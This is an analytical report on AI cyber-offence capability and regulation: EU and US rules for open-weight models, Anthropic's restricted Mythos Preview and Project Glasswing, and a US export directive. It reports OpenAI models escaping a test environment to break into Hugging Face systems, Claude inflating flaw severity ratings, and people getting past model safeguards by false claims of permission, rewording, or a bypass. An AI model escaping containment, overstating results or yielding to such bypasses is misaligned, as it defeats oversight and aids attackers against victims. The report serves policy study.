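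Security specialists argued over publishing attack tools long before AI models could operate them. The usual examples are Metasploit, a free penetration-testing framework, and Cobalt Strike, a product testers use to imitate an intruder inside a network. During the Exchange dispute, the researcher Marcus Hutchins doubted that publishing a working exploit for a flaw like the one in Exchange benefited anyone. Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero, Google's team that hunts for unknown flaws, asked in reply whether Metasploit had no benefit either.

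Ormandy replied that testers rely on Metasploit to check whether an attack would work on their clients' systems. Without public tools, only organisations able to build or buy their own could do so. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, argued in 2021 that a public exploit can also give organisations the incentive they need to install a patch. CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher’s Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate* reports her view alongside analysts' reply that some small organisations lack the staff to patch quickly. Matt Graeber of the security company Red Canary suggested that researchers study exploits privately and publish advice on defence instead. That would work for a single flaw, but a tester who wants to examine a whole network needs the tool itself.

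The opposing argument is that publication saves criminals the work of developing tools. As Malwarebytes summarises it, public exploit code helps everyone, including criminals who have not yet written their own. Cobalt Strike is the standard precedent. Its makers meant it for legitimate testing, but it later became a favourite among cybercriminals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Villager Pen Testing Tool Hits 11,000 PyPI Downloads*. This history shows that criminals will adopt a good tool made for defenders, but not how many of their attacks would have failed without it. Moussouris's argument also lacks a count of the servers that owners patched because an exploit was public.

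The attacks of 2026 are a reason to give more weight to the work these tools save criminals. Someone using Metasploit still has to know what to try next, while the new tools do much of that work. Italy's cyber incident team concluded that they let even loosely organised attackers reach a level that used to require skilled operators. ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) likewise describes ARTEX as usable by people with minimal computer skills. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Sabin that autonomous attacks cause a lot of suspicious activity, which can make them easier to detect. But he added that a thief may only need to take the data before anyone responds, and that some firms that investigate break-ins were turning clients away because they were short of staff.

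Defenders can use the same automation to test more of their systems, more often. But repairing a flaw takes them longer than finding it, while an attacker can use it at once. So for now the tools seem to help attackers more, at least against organisations that are slow to patch. Even so, any single tool may add little risk, because an attacker who could no longer get CyberStrikeAI in November 2026 could still download a fork of it, a copy of ARTEX, or a rival such as Cairn.

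## European and US state law: duties on the developer

The developers who withdrew ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI did so by choice. Companies that train the most powerful models have legal duties in the European Union and California, and will have them in New York from January 2027. These laws require developers to assess a model's dangers and report serious incidents, but none bans the publication of weights. The EU can also order a model off the market.

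### Which models the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since August 2025. They bind the provider, meaning the company or person that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, notes that posting a model on Hugging Face is enough to bring it under the Act, so developers in China and the United States must also comply.

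The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause harm on a large scale. Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) has systemic risk, though a provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission, the EU's executive, can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk because of its capabilities.

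A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters the model uses for each token (word fragment) by the number of tokens in the training data, then by six. For a model that uses all of its 200 billion parameters and trains on 25 trillion tokens, that gives 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the threshold. But many open-weight models use only some of their parameters for each token. One that uses 40 billion and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the threshold.

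An efficient model could therefore be good at hacking and still fall outside the presumption. De Gregorio calls compute an imperfect proxy and wants regulators to adjust for what tests show a model can do. The Commission's power to designate models allows this, but only if someone has tested the model and reported the results to it.

### Where the open-source exemption ends

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four basic duties: to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's official text of *Article 53* exempts providers of open-source models from the first two. To qualify, they must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share it. The exemption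 does not apply to models with systemic risk.

De Gregorio thought it unclear whether the open-source exemption required providers to publish their training data. If it did, most open-weight models would not qualify, and if it didn't, dangerous ones might escape scrutiny. Article 53 does not list training data among what providers must publish, so an open-weight model with a permissive licence can qualify. The danger he describes is therefore limited to models below the compute threshold that the Commission has not designated as posing systemic risk.

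### Systemic-risk duties and the Code of Practice

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives providers of systemic-risk models four further duties. They must test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on from intruders.

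The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence here includes helping unskilled attackers and making skilled ones more effective, for instance by automating the search for vulnerabilities. A signatory may put a model on the market only if it judges the risks acceptable and expects them to remain so, as the law firm CMS explains in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*.

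### One open-weight model under these rules

Suppose a company outside the EU trains the 200-billion-parameter model described above and plans to publish its weights. Early tests suggest that the model can find vulnerabilities and write working exploits.

1. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold, and appoint a representative in the EU. An open release does not get in the way of either.
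2. It must test the model. Users will be able to remove the safeguards, so it should also test a version without them. OpenAI did something similar before releasing gpt-oss, as Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, describe.
3. It must reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The Code asks for safeguards that hold up under attack, including further training by users, and that suit the way the company will release the model. The provider of a closed model can tighten its filters later. This company has to judge before release how people will use and alter the model for years.
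4. It must protect the weights from theft. This matters until release, particularly if defenders are using the model first to find and fix flaws. Once anyone can download the weights there is nothing left to steal, and the Code ends the duty at that point.
5. It must watch for new risks after release. The provider of a closed model can look for abuse in its own records. This company can search forums, code-sharing sites and known malware for signs of misuse, and ask hosting platforms for help, but it can't see what people do with their copies.
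6. It must report serious incidents. The Code allows two days for a first report on serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and up to 15 days for some other harms. But the company may never learn of an incident. A hospital hit by ransomware seldom knows which model the attackers used, and De Gregorio points out that an open-weight model leaves its developer no record of the attack.
7. It must carry out any corrective measures the Commission orders. The company can take down its own copy, but can't retrieve the others.

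A developer can meet the duties that apply before release as easily for an open-weight model as for a closed one, but the duties to monitor use, report incidents and correct problems depend heavily on control that the developer gives up when it publishes the weights.

The law also does little about altered copies. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For this model, that threshold would be 10²⁵ operations, and removing the safeguards would take a tiny fraction of that. A person who publishes a version without safeguards would therefore usually have none of the duties above.

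### Do the rules fit open release?

De Gregorio argues that the EU's rules were designed mainly for closed models and rely on safeguards that stop working once the weights are public. He was writing about the third draft of the Code, and the final version addresses part of his criticism. The duty to secure weights now ends when the developer publishes them, and safeguards must suit the method of release. Neither change lets the developer detect or stop misuse after release.

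Petropoulos and colleagues object instead that developers alone decide whether to release a model, with no shared standard. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than models already available. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Their think tank, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), proposes release standards in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*. More capable models would need stronger evidence of safety, and the most dangerous weights would go only to researchers whose identity has been checked.

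The AI Act already partly does this for systemic-risk models, because the Commission can demand a provider's evidence and test the model itself. But providers still decide what level of risk is acceptable. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), objects that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. It urges the EU to build the capacity to check claims about training compute and test results.

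The difficulty may grow if lawmakers have closed models in mind when they respond to accidents. After an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, US lawmakers proposed that developers be able to suspend or shut down their models in an emergency (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). An open-weight developer could do that only for copies it runs itself.

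### Which open-weight developers have signed

As of September 2026, the signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* included Mistral, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and IBM, all of which publish open-weight models. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot had not signed.

Chinese model developers also stayed out of a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content. 虎嗅网's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, names only one Chinese-funded signatory, the computer maker Lenovo. According to the commentary, signing could help the developers sell in Europe but might bring them into conflict with Chinese limits on sending model weights abroad.

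Signing is voluntary, and a company can comply with the law without it. Non-signatories must show compliance in some other way, and Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, expects them to get more requests for information. Signing doesn't prove compliance. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the Chinese developers comply, because much of the evidence goes only to regulators.

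### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model directly, and require a provider to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before then it could only ask providers to cooperate. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced a confidential online tool through which people working with providers can report violations. EU whistleblower law protects them from retaliation.

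The AI Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and later. It left the duties on general-purpose models in place.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they protect their weights, what access they give outside testers, and how they monitor use after release, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the companies.

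The requests followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required this report but might not require one for similar incidents in future.

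OpenAI had filed no formal report on a later incident called "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it.

Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers such incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market. *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (虎嗅网, 2026) calls this a structural gap, because a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. But Article 55 explicitly requires providers to assess risks that stem from development. The answer matters a good deal for open-weight models, because their developers have full control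 only before release.

In September a Commission spokesman pointed out that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this as the first time the Commission publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It was still gathering information late that month.

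The AI Office has a small staff for its task. Soares reports that it had 145 employees in July 2026, with 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI thinks the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and suggests it could start with cyber risk.

### California and New York

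California's first attempt at such a law, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms. De Gregorio argues that this kind of liability favours closed models, because open-weight developers can't see or control how others use their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, writing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

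A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which relies mainly on transparency. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which legislators then amended to bring it closer to California's law.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Annual revenue at which the main duties apply | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
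| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
| Whistleblowers | Bans retaliation against staff who work on safety risks; large developers need an anonymous internal channel | No protections of its own |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
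| Open-weight models | No exemption | No exemption |

Both states' compute thresholds are ten times the EU's. The 200-billion-parameter model in the example would have systemic-risk duties in Europe but none under either state law. A larger model from a small company would also escape most of the state duties because of the revenue test.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, a summary of their risk assessments. An open-weight developer can do both as easily as any other developer. CMS calls the duties relatively light, since the law does not forbid releasing a model with catastrophic risks and a $1 million fine would hardly deter a large company.

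The law also covers only part of the cyber threat. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For cyberattacks, the model must also be acting without meaningful human oversight. A ransomware attack in which a gang directs an open-weight model through each step would probably fall outside this part of the definition, however much the model helped.

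Federal politicians have tried to override state laws like these. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't itself repeal state laws, which remain binding unless a court or Congress overrides them. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. This may make it harder for Trump to get an override through Congress. The federal government's framework for testing models before release is voluntary.

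### Reporting by software vendors

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most hardware and software sold in the EU, requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting in their products. The reporting rules apply from 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must send an early warning to a national cybersecurity team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

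Suppose criminals use the open-weight model to find a flaw in a German vendor's router and break into its customers' networks. The vendor must report the attacks within 24 hours of learning about them, whether or not it knows the criminals used AI. The model's developer can report them only if someone traces them to its model and tells it. An open release therefore affects the vendor's duty much less than the developer's.

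But a company has to send the early warning only when someone is exploiting a flaw. If a researcher uses the same model to find the flaw first and tells the company privately, the company does not have to notify the authorities until someone exploits it. The reporting rules do not cover volunteers who maintain free software outside any commercial activity, but they do cover companies that build that software into their own products.

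## Claude Mythos Preview: withholding a model and sharing it with defenders

The European and US laws leave the decision to release a model mostly to its developer. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, decided not to release its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead gave it to about 50 organisations, most of which build or maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a similarly strong model.

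Anthropic notes in its *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, that its safety policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model whose cyber skill came from being good at programming and reasoning, so withholding it also meant withholding everything else it could do.

### What the model could do

According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found thousands of vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of these vulnerabilities without human guidance. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

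Anthropic also ran controlled tests. In CyberGym, a model must reproduce 1,507 known flaws in open-source software from short descriptions. Mythos Preview reproduced 83% of them on the first attempt, and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, reproduced 67%. In another test, Anthropic gave its models a collection of crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked them to build working exploits. Mythos Preview exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and did so unreliably. The test left out Firefox's sandbox and some other defences, so it was easier than attacking a real user's browser.

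AISI describes its own tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, partly because the simulation has no penalty for setting off alarms.

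AISI later tested a newer version of the model and reported the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer version finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. It also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment that the earlier version could not finish, in three of ten.

Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating the model's capabilities. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in writing exploits, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The advance in finding flaws was less clear. The number of severe vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations in May was 262% above its 2025 level, but Project Glasswing had also greatly increased spending on the search. Older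 models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws mostly because it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

Writing exploits matters more to an attacker than finding flaws, because a flaw is of little use without a working exploit. The evidence therefore supports Anthropic's main reason for caution better than it supports the company's claims about finding flaws.

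### Who got access, and on what terms

The launch partners were the Linux Foundation and ten companies: Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

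Participants could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their requests with classifiers, which automatically sort requests by how dangerous they are. The classifiers detected three kinds of use: those that are almost never innocent, such as writing computer worms; exploit development; and common security work, such as searching for vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not block any requests on this basis, because defenders need to do much of what an attacker does. It relied instead on vetting participants beforehand and being able to spot misuse afterwards.

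On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware among the industries Anthropic wanted to cover better. Each organisation had to meet security requirements before joining. Anthropic chose organisations whose code would be catastrophic to compromise, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU agency ENISA also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

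### One model in a public and a restricted version

In the June announcement, Anthropic said it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. One week later, on 9 June, it released a model of this class to the public and said its new safeguards were robust enough. Anthropic sold the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers that detected requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation (training another model on its answers), and passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards on Claude Mythos 5, the restricted version, and provided it to the Glasswing participants.

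Anthropic set the filters cautiously, so they also caught harmless requests, but they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets around the safeguards, and found none. AISI made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic began storing all traffic to both versions for 30 days to help detect misuse. Later in June, the US government ordered restrictions on both versions.

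The split let ordinary customers use the model for other work without giving everyone its hacking capabilities. It works only while the model's weights stay private, because anyone who had them would in effect have Mythos 5.

In August, Anthropic began letting business customers have Mythos 5 scan code they own, without sharing the model itself. Customers receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, and SecurityWeek reports that a person still has to approve each fix.

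On 6 October the company replaced the invitation-based system with one to which security professionals can apply. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | What the tier allows | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals, including open-source maintainers and independent researchers | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether vulnerabilities are real | Two days |
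| Red Team Access | Organisations with penetration testers | Authorised penetration tests and exploit development | Two weeks, though high demand has caused delays |
| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems such as power grids | High-risk tests of those systems | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

Individuals must show a government identity document. Red teams must also provide evidence such as professional certifications or a redacted test report, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A request to a model seldom shows whether the sender has permission. Anthropic partly addresses this by checking the person or organisation once, instead of trying to judge each request from its wording. Existing Glasswing members moved to the top tier.

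### From a finding to a patch

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Most partners had each found hundreds in their own software. Outsiders can't check the total, because the partners keep most details private until users have had time to install patches. Some partners gave their own figures. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

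Anthropic reports that its own search covered over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. One of the flaws it found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview built an exploit for this flaw that would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, so that a fake bank site would look genuine.

Each finding starts as a candidate, which may be just a crash or a guess that something is wrong. One of six outside security firms, or sometimes Anthropic, then tries to reproduce the problem and judges how serious it is. If the problem is real, the reviewers check whether a fix already exists and write a detailed report for the maintainers, the people who look after the software. Some maintainers ask for unreviewed findings, which Anthropic sends to them directly.

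The maintainers have to understand the report, decide whether the flaw matters in their software, write a patch that doesn't break anything else, and release it. Then every user has to install it. The wolfSSL maintainers had released a patch by May, but installation can be slow for a library like this because other companies build it into their products and have to pass the update on to their own customers.

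Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for open-source software. On 2 November it stood as follows:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from all Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Not every report went through every stage, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 directly, without outside review. Some of those unreviewed reports may be false alarms. Anthropic and the firms had also not yet reported many confirmed flaws, because they lacked the capacity.

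About 12% of the reported flaws had a known patch, twice the share in May, when *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 reports and 97 patches. But over the same period, the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. The patch count misses some fixes, since maintainers may fix a flaw without announcing it, and many of the reports were recent. Even so, maintainers were receiving reports much faster than they were fixing flaws.

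### Why patching became the bottleneck

A company can search for flaws faster by paying for more computing power. But checking, reporting and repairing them still takes skilled people, whose number has not grown at the same rate. Before AI models could search on this scale, fewer flaws were reported because they were hard to find.

Who owns the code also makes a large difference. Business customers used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. These companies owned the software, so they could decide what to change and assign paid staff to it. Open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers who receive reports from strangers. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, but this presumably covers only the flaws that had already been patched, which were a small minority.

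Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down to give them more time to design patches. They were already handling many poor reports that others had produced with AI. Even correct findings from a well-run programme add to this work. For wolfSSL alone, Anthropic lists a dozen flaws, from certificate forgery to minor memory errors.

Wrong or exaggerated reports also take up time. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information, examined Anthropic's records about five months into the project. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, he compared severity ratings for the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. If the partners' ratings were similarly inflated, the figure of 10,000 serious flaws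 would be too high.

The results for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, were more modest. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities, but the maintainers confirmed only one, which they considered minor. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools had. But curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs, and its maintainers had already used several AI scanners, so these results are weak evidence of what the model would find in neglected software.

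Delays in reporting flaws also waste work. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. VulnCheck reports a similar case in the encryption software OpenSSL, where the security start-up AISLE had found the flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Such duplication will happen more often if confirmed findings go unreported for months while other people run similar models on the same code. Attackers could also find the flaws in the meantime.

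Anthropic put more money into repairs in August, when it promised $35 million in credits to organisations that patch open-source software or automate parts of the work (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). Credits pay for a model that can draft a patch, but someone who knows the software still has to decide whether to accept it. Paying maintainers for their time would address the shortage more directly.

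### How OpenAI handled access

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber also gives vetted defenders a model with fewer restrictions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the company was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, a different membership from that of the early Project Glasswing. Members could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained for defensive work that refuses fewer legitimate requests. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announces a limited preview of a successor, which began on 7 May.

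OpenAI had released the ordinary GPT-5.5 to the public two weeks before. It finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, as often as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. Sceptics pointed out that no wave of attacks followed, and asked whether Anthropic had needed to hold its model back. Epoch AI replied that the version Anthropic gave to its partners was considerably better at writing exploits than GPT-5.5. The lack of a visible disaster within a few weeks is also weak evidence, since intruders often try to go unnoticed and victims rarely learn what software the intruders used.

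Anthropic's and OpenAI's methods have since become similar. Both sell a filtered model to the public and loosen the restrictions for people whose identity and work they have checked. OpenAI's approach reached many small defenders sooner, while Anthropic's at first gave the strongest capability to fewer people who might misuse it or lose control of their accounts.

### Should a private company choose?

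The most basic objection is that nobody elected Anthropic or OpenAI to decide which defenders get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that security companies and infrastructure operators are rushing to get access, and that organisations have lobbied Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. A security company without access may lose customers to one that has it.

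Anthropic's defence is partly that someone had to choose quickly who got access, and no public body had a process for doing so. The company consulted the US government and suggested that an independent organisation might eventually take over large projects of this kind. Its October rules made the choice less arbitrary by telling applicants what evidence they need, but they did not make Anthropic accountable for it. Anthropic still judges the applications and can withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, but the programme's rules mention no appeal to anyone outside the company.

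Smaller defenders and other countries had a related complaint about who was included. All 11 launch partners are headquartered in the United States, and most are very large. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need such tools, but Project Glasswing had about 200 members in June.

A patch protects everyone who installs it, not only the organisation that found the flaw. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation's developers repair their software, a clinic in Kenya that installs the update gains as much as a bank in New York. This is a good reason to start with the makers of widely used software when only a few organisations can have access. But their patches don't fix software written specially for the clinic or mistakes in how it set up its network, and they don't help anyone who can't install updates quickly. Three security organisations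 warned in a joint report, cited by CyberScoop, that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI faster than defenders can patch. Individuals had to wait six months before the October tiers opened the programme to them.

### Did the restriction serve sales?

Withholding a product as too dangerous can also advertise it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares the announcement with OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back GPT-2, a text generator that seems harmless by current standards. The article says the caution might be justified but that the announcement had "elements of a publicity stunt". The security expert Bruce Schneier was harsher in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, where he called the project a fantastic PR move, denied that Mythos was better than other models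 at finding vulnerabilities, and objected that Anthropic withheld details while almost nothing was patched.

The evidence supports part of this. Stenberg's experience and Epoch AI's review both cast doubt on whether the model is much better at finding flaws than earlier ones. Anthropic's figures also have unexplained gaps. When Garrity checked, the company's summary counted 421 patched findings, but its detailed list showed only 202. And the credits introduced about 50 major organisations to a product they would later have to pay for.

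But AISI has nothing to sell, and its tests showed a real advance over earlier models. Anthropic also gave up two months of public sales, though it gained attention in return. Its secrecy about unpatched flaws follows ordinary disclosure practice. Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding so that outsiders can check its claims later. The hash is a digital fingerprint that would no longer match if the company altered the record. Because the programme can serve both safety and sales, demanding outside checks is a better response to the commercial motive than dismissing the programme.

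### Do attackers have alternatives anyway?

Tom Uren, a cybersecurity analyst, argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that trying to keep dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle". He describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two older closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker told the models he had permission to test the systems. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models' safeguards flagged his requests only ten times, and he could continue by rewording them. Uren thinks the same man could now use an open-weight model on his own computer. He would rather governments improve the security of the systems attackers target.

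His example shows that attackers don't need a model like Mythos Preview for ordinary break-ins, but not that they already had an equivalent for finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-tested software, which was the danger Anthropic had in mind. AISLE has reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a flaw that someone has already found may be much easier than discovering it in a large program, and Mythos Preview was unusually strong at the further step of turning a flaw into an exploit.

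Uren's point about the future is harder to answer, and Anthropic largely agrees with it. In June it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Withholding Mythos Preview could therefore only buy time, and the open-weight model GLM-5.3 would soon be a test of how much. The value of that time depends on whether developers use it to fix flaws. Partners with their own engineers, such as Mozilla, could use it well. But nearly seven months after the launch, most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source software still had no known patch.

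## The US export directive against two Anthropic models, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted defenders on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The department withdrew the order on 30 June. The United States had never before used export controls to decide who could use an AI model, and it is still unclear whether the law allows this.

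### From the order to its withdrawal

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing the licence requirement. The requirement covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, wherever they were, including Anthropic's employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern. The law firm Spencer Fane, which represented a customer in a lawsuit over the order, says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide that night. Its other models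 stayed online.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relates the government's case as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He compared the result of the bypass to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the flaws found through the bypass were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without one.

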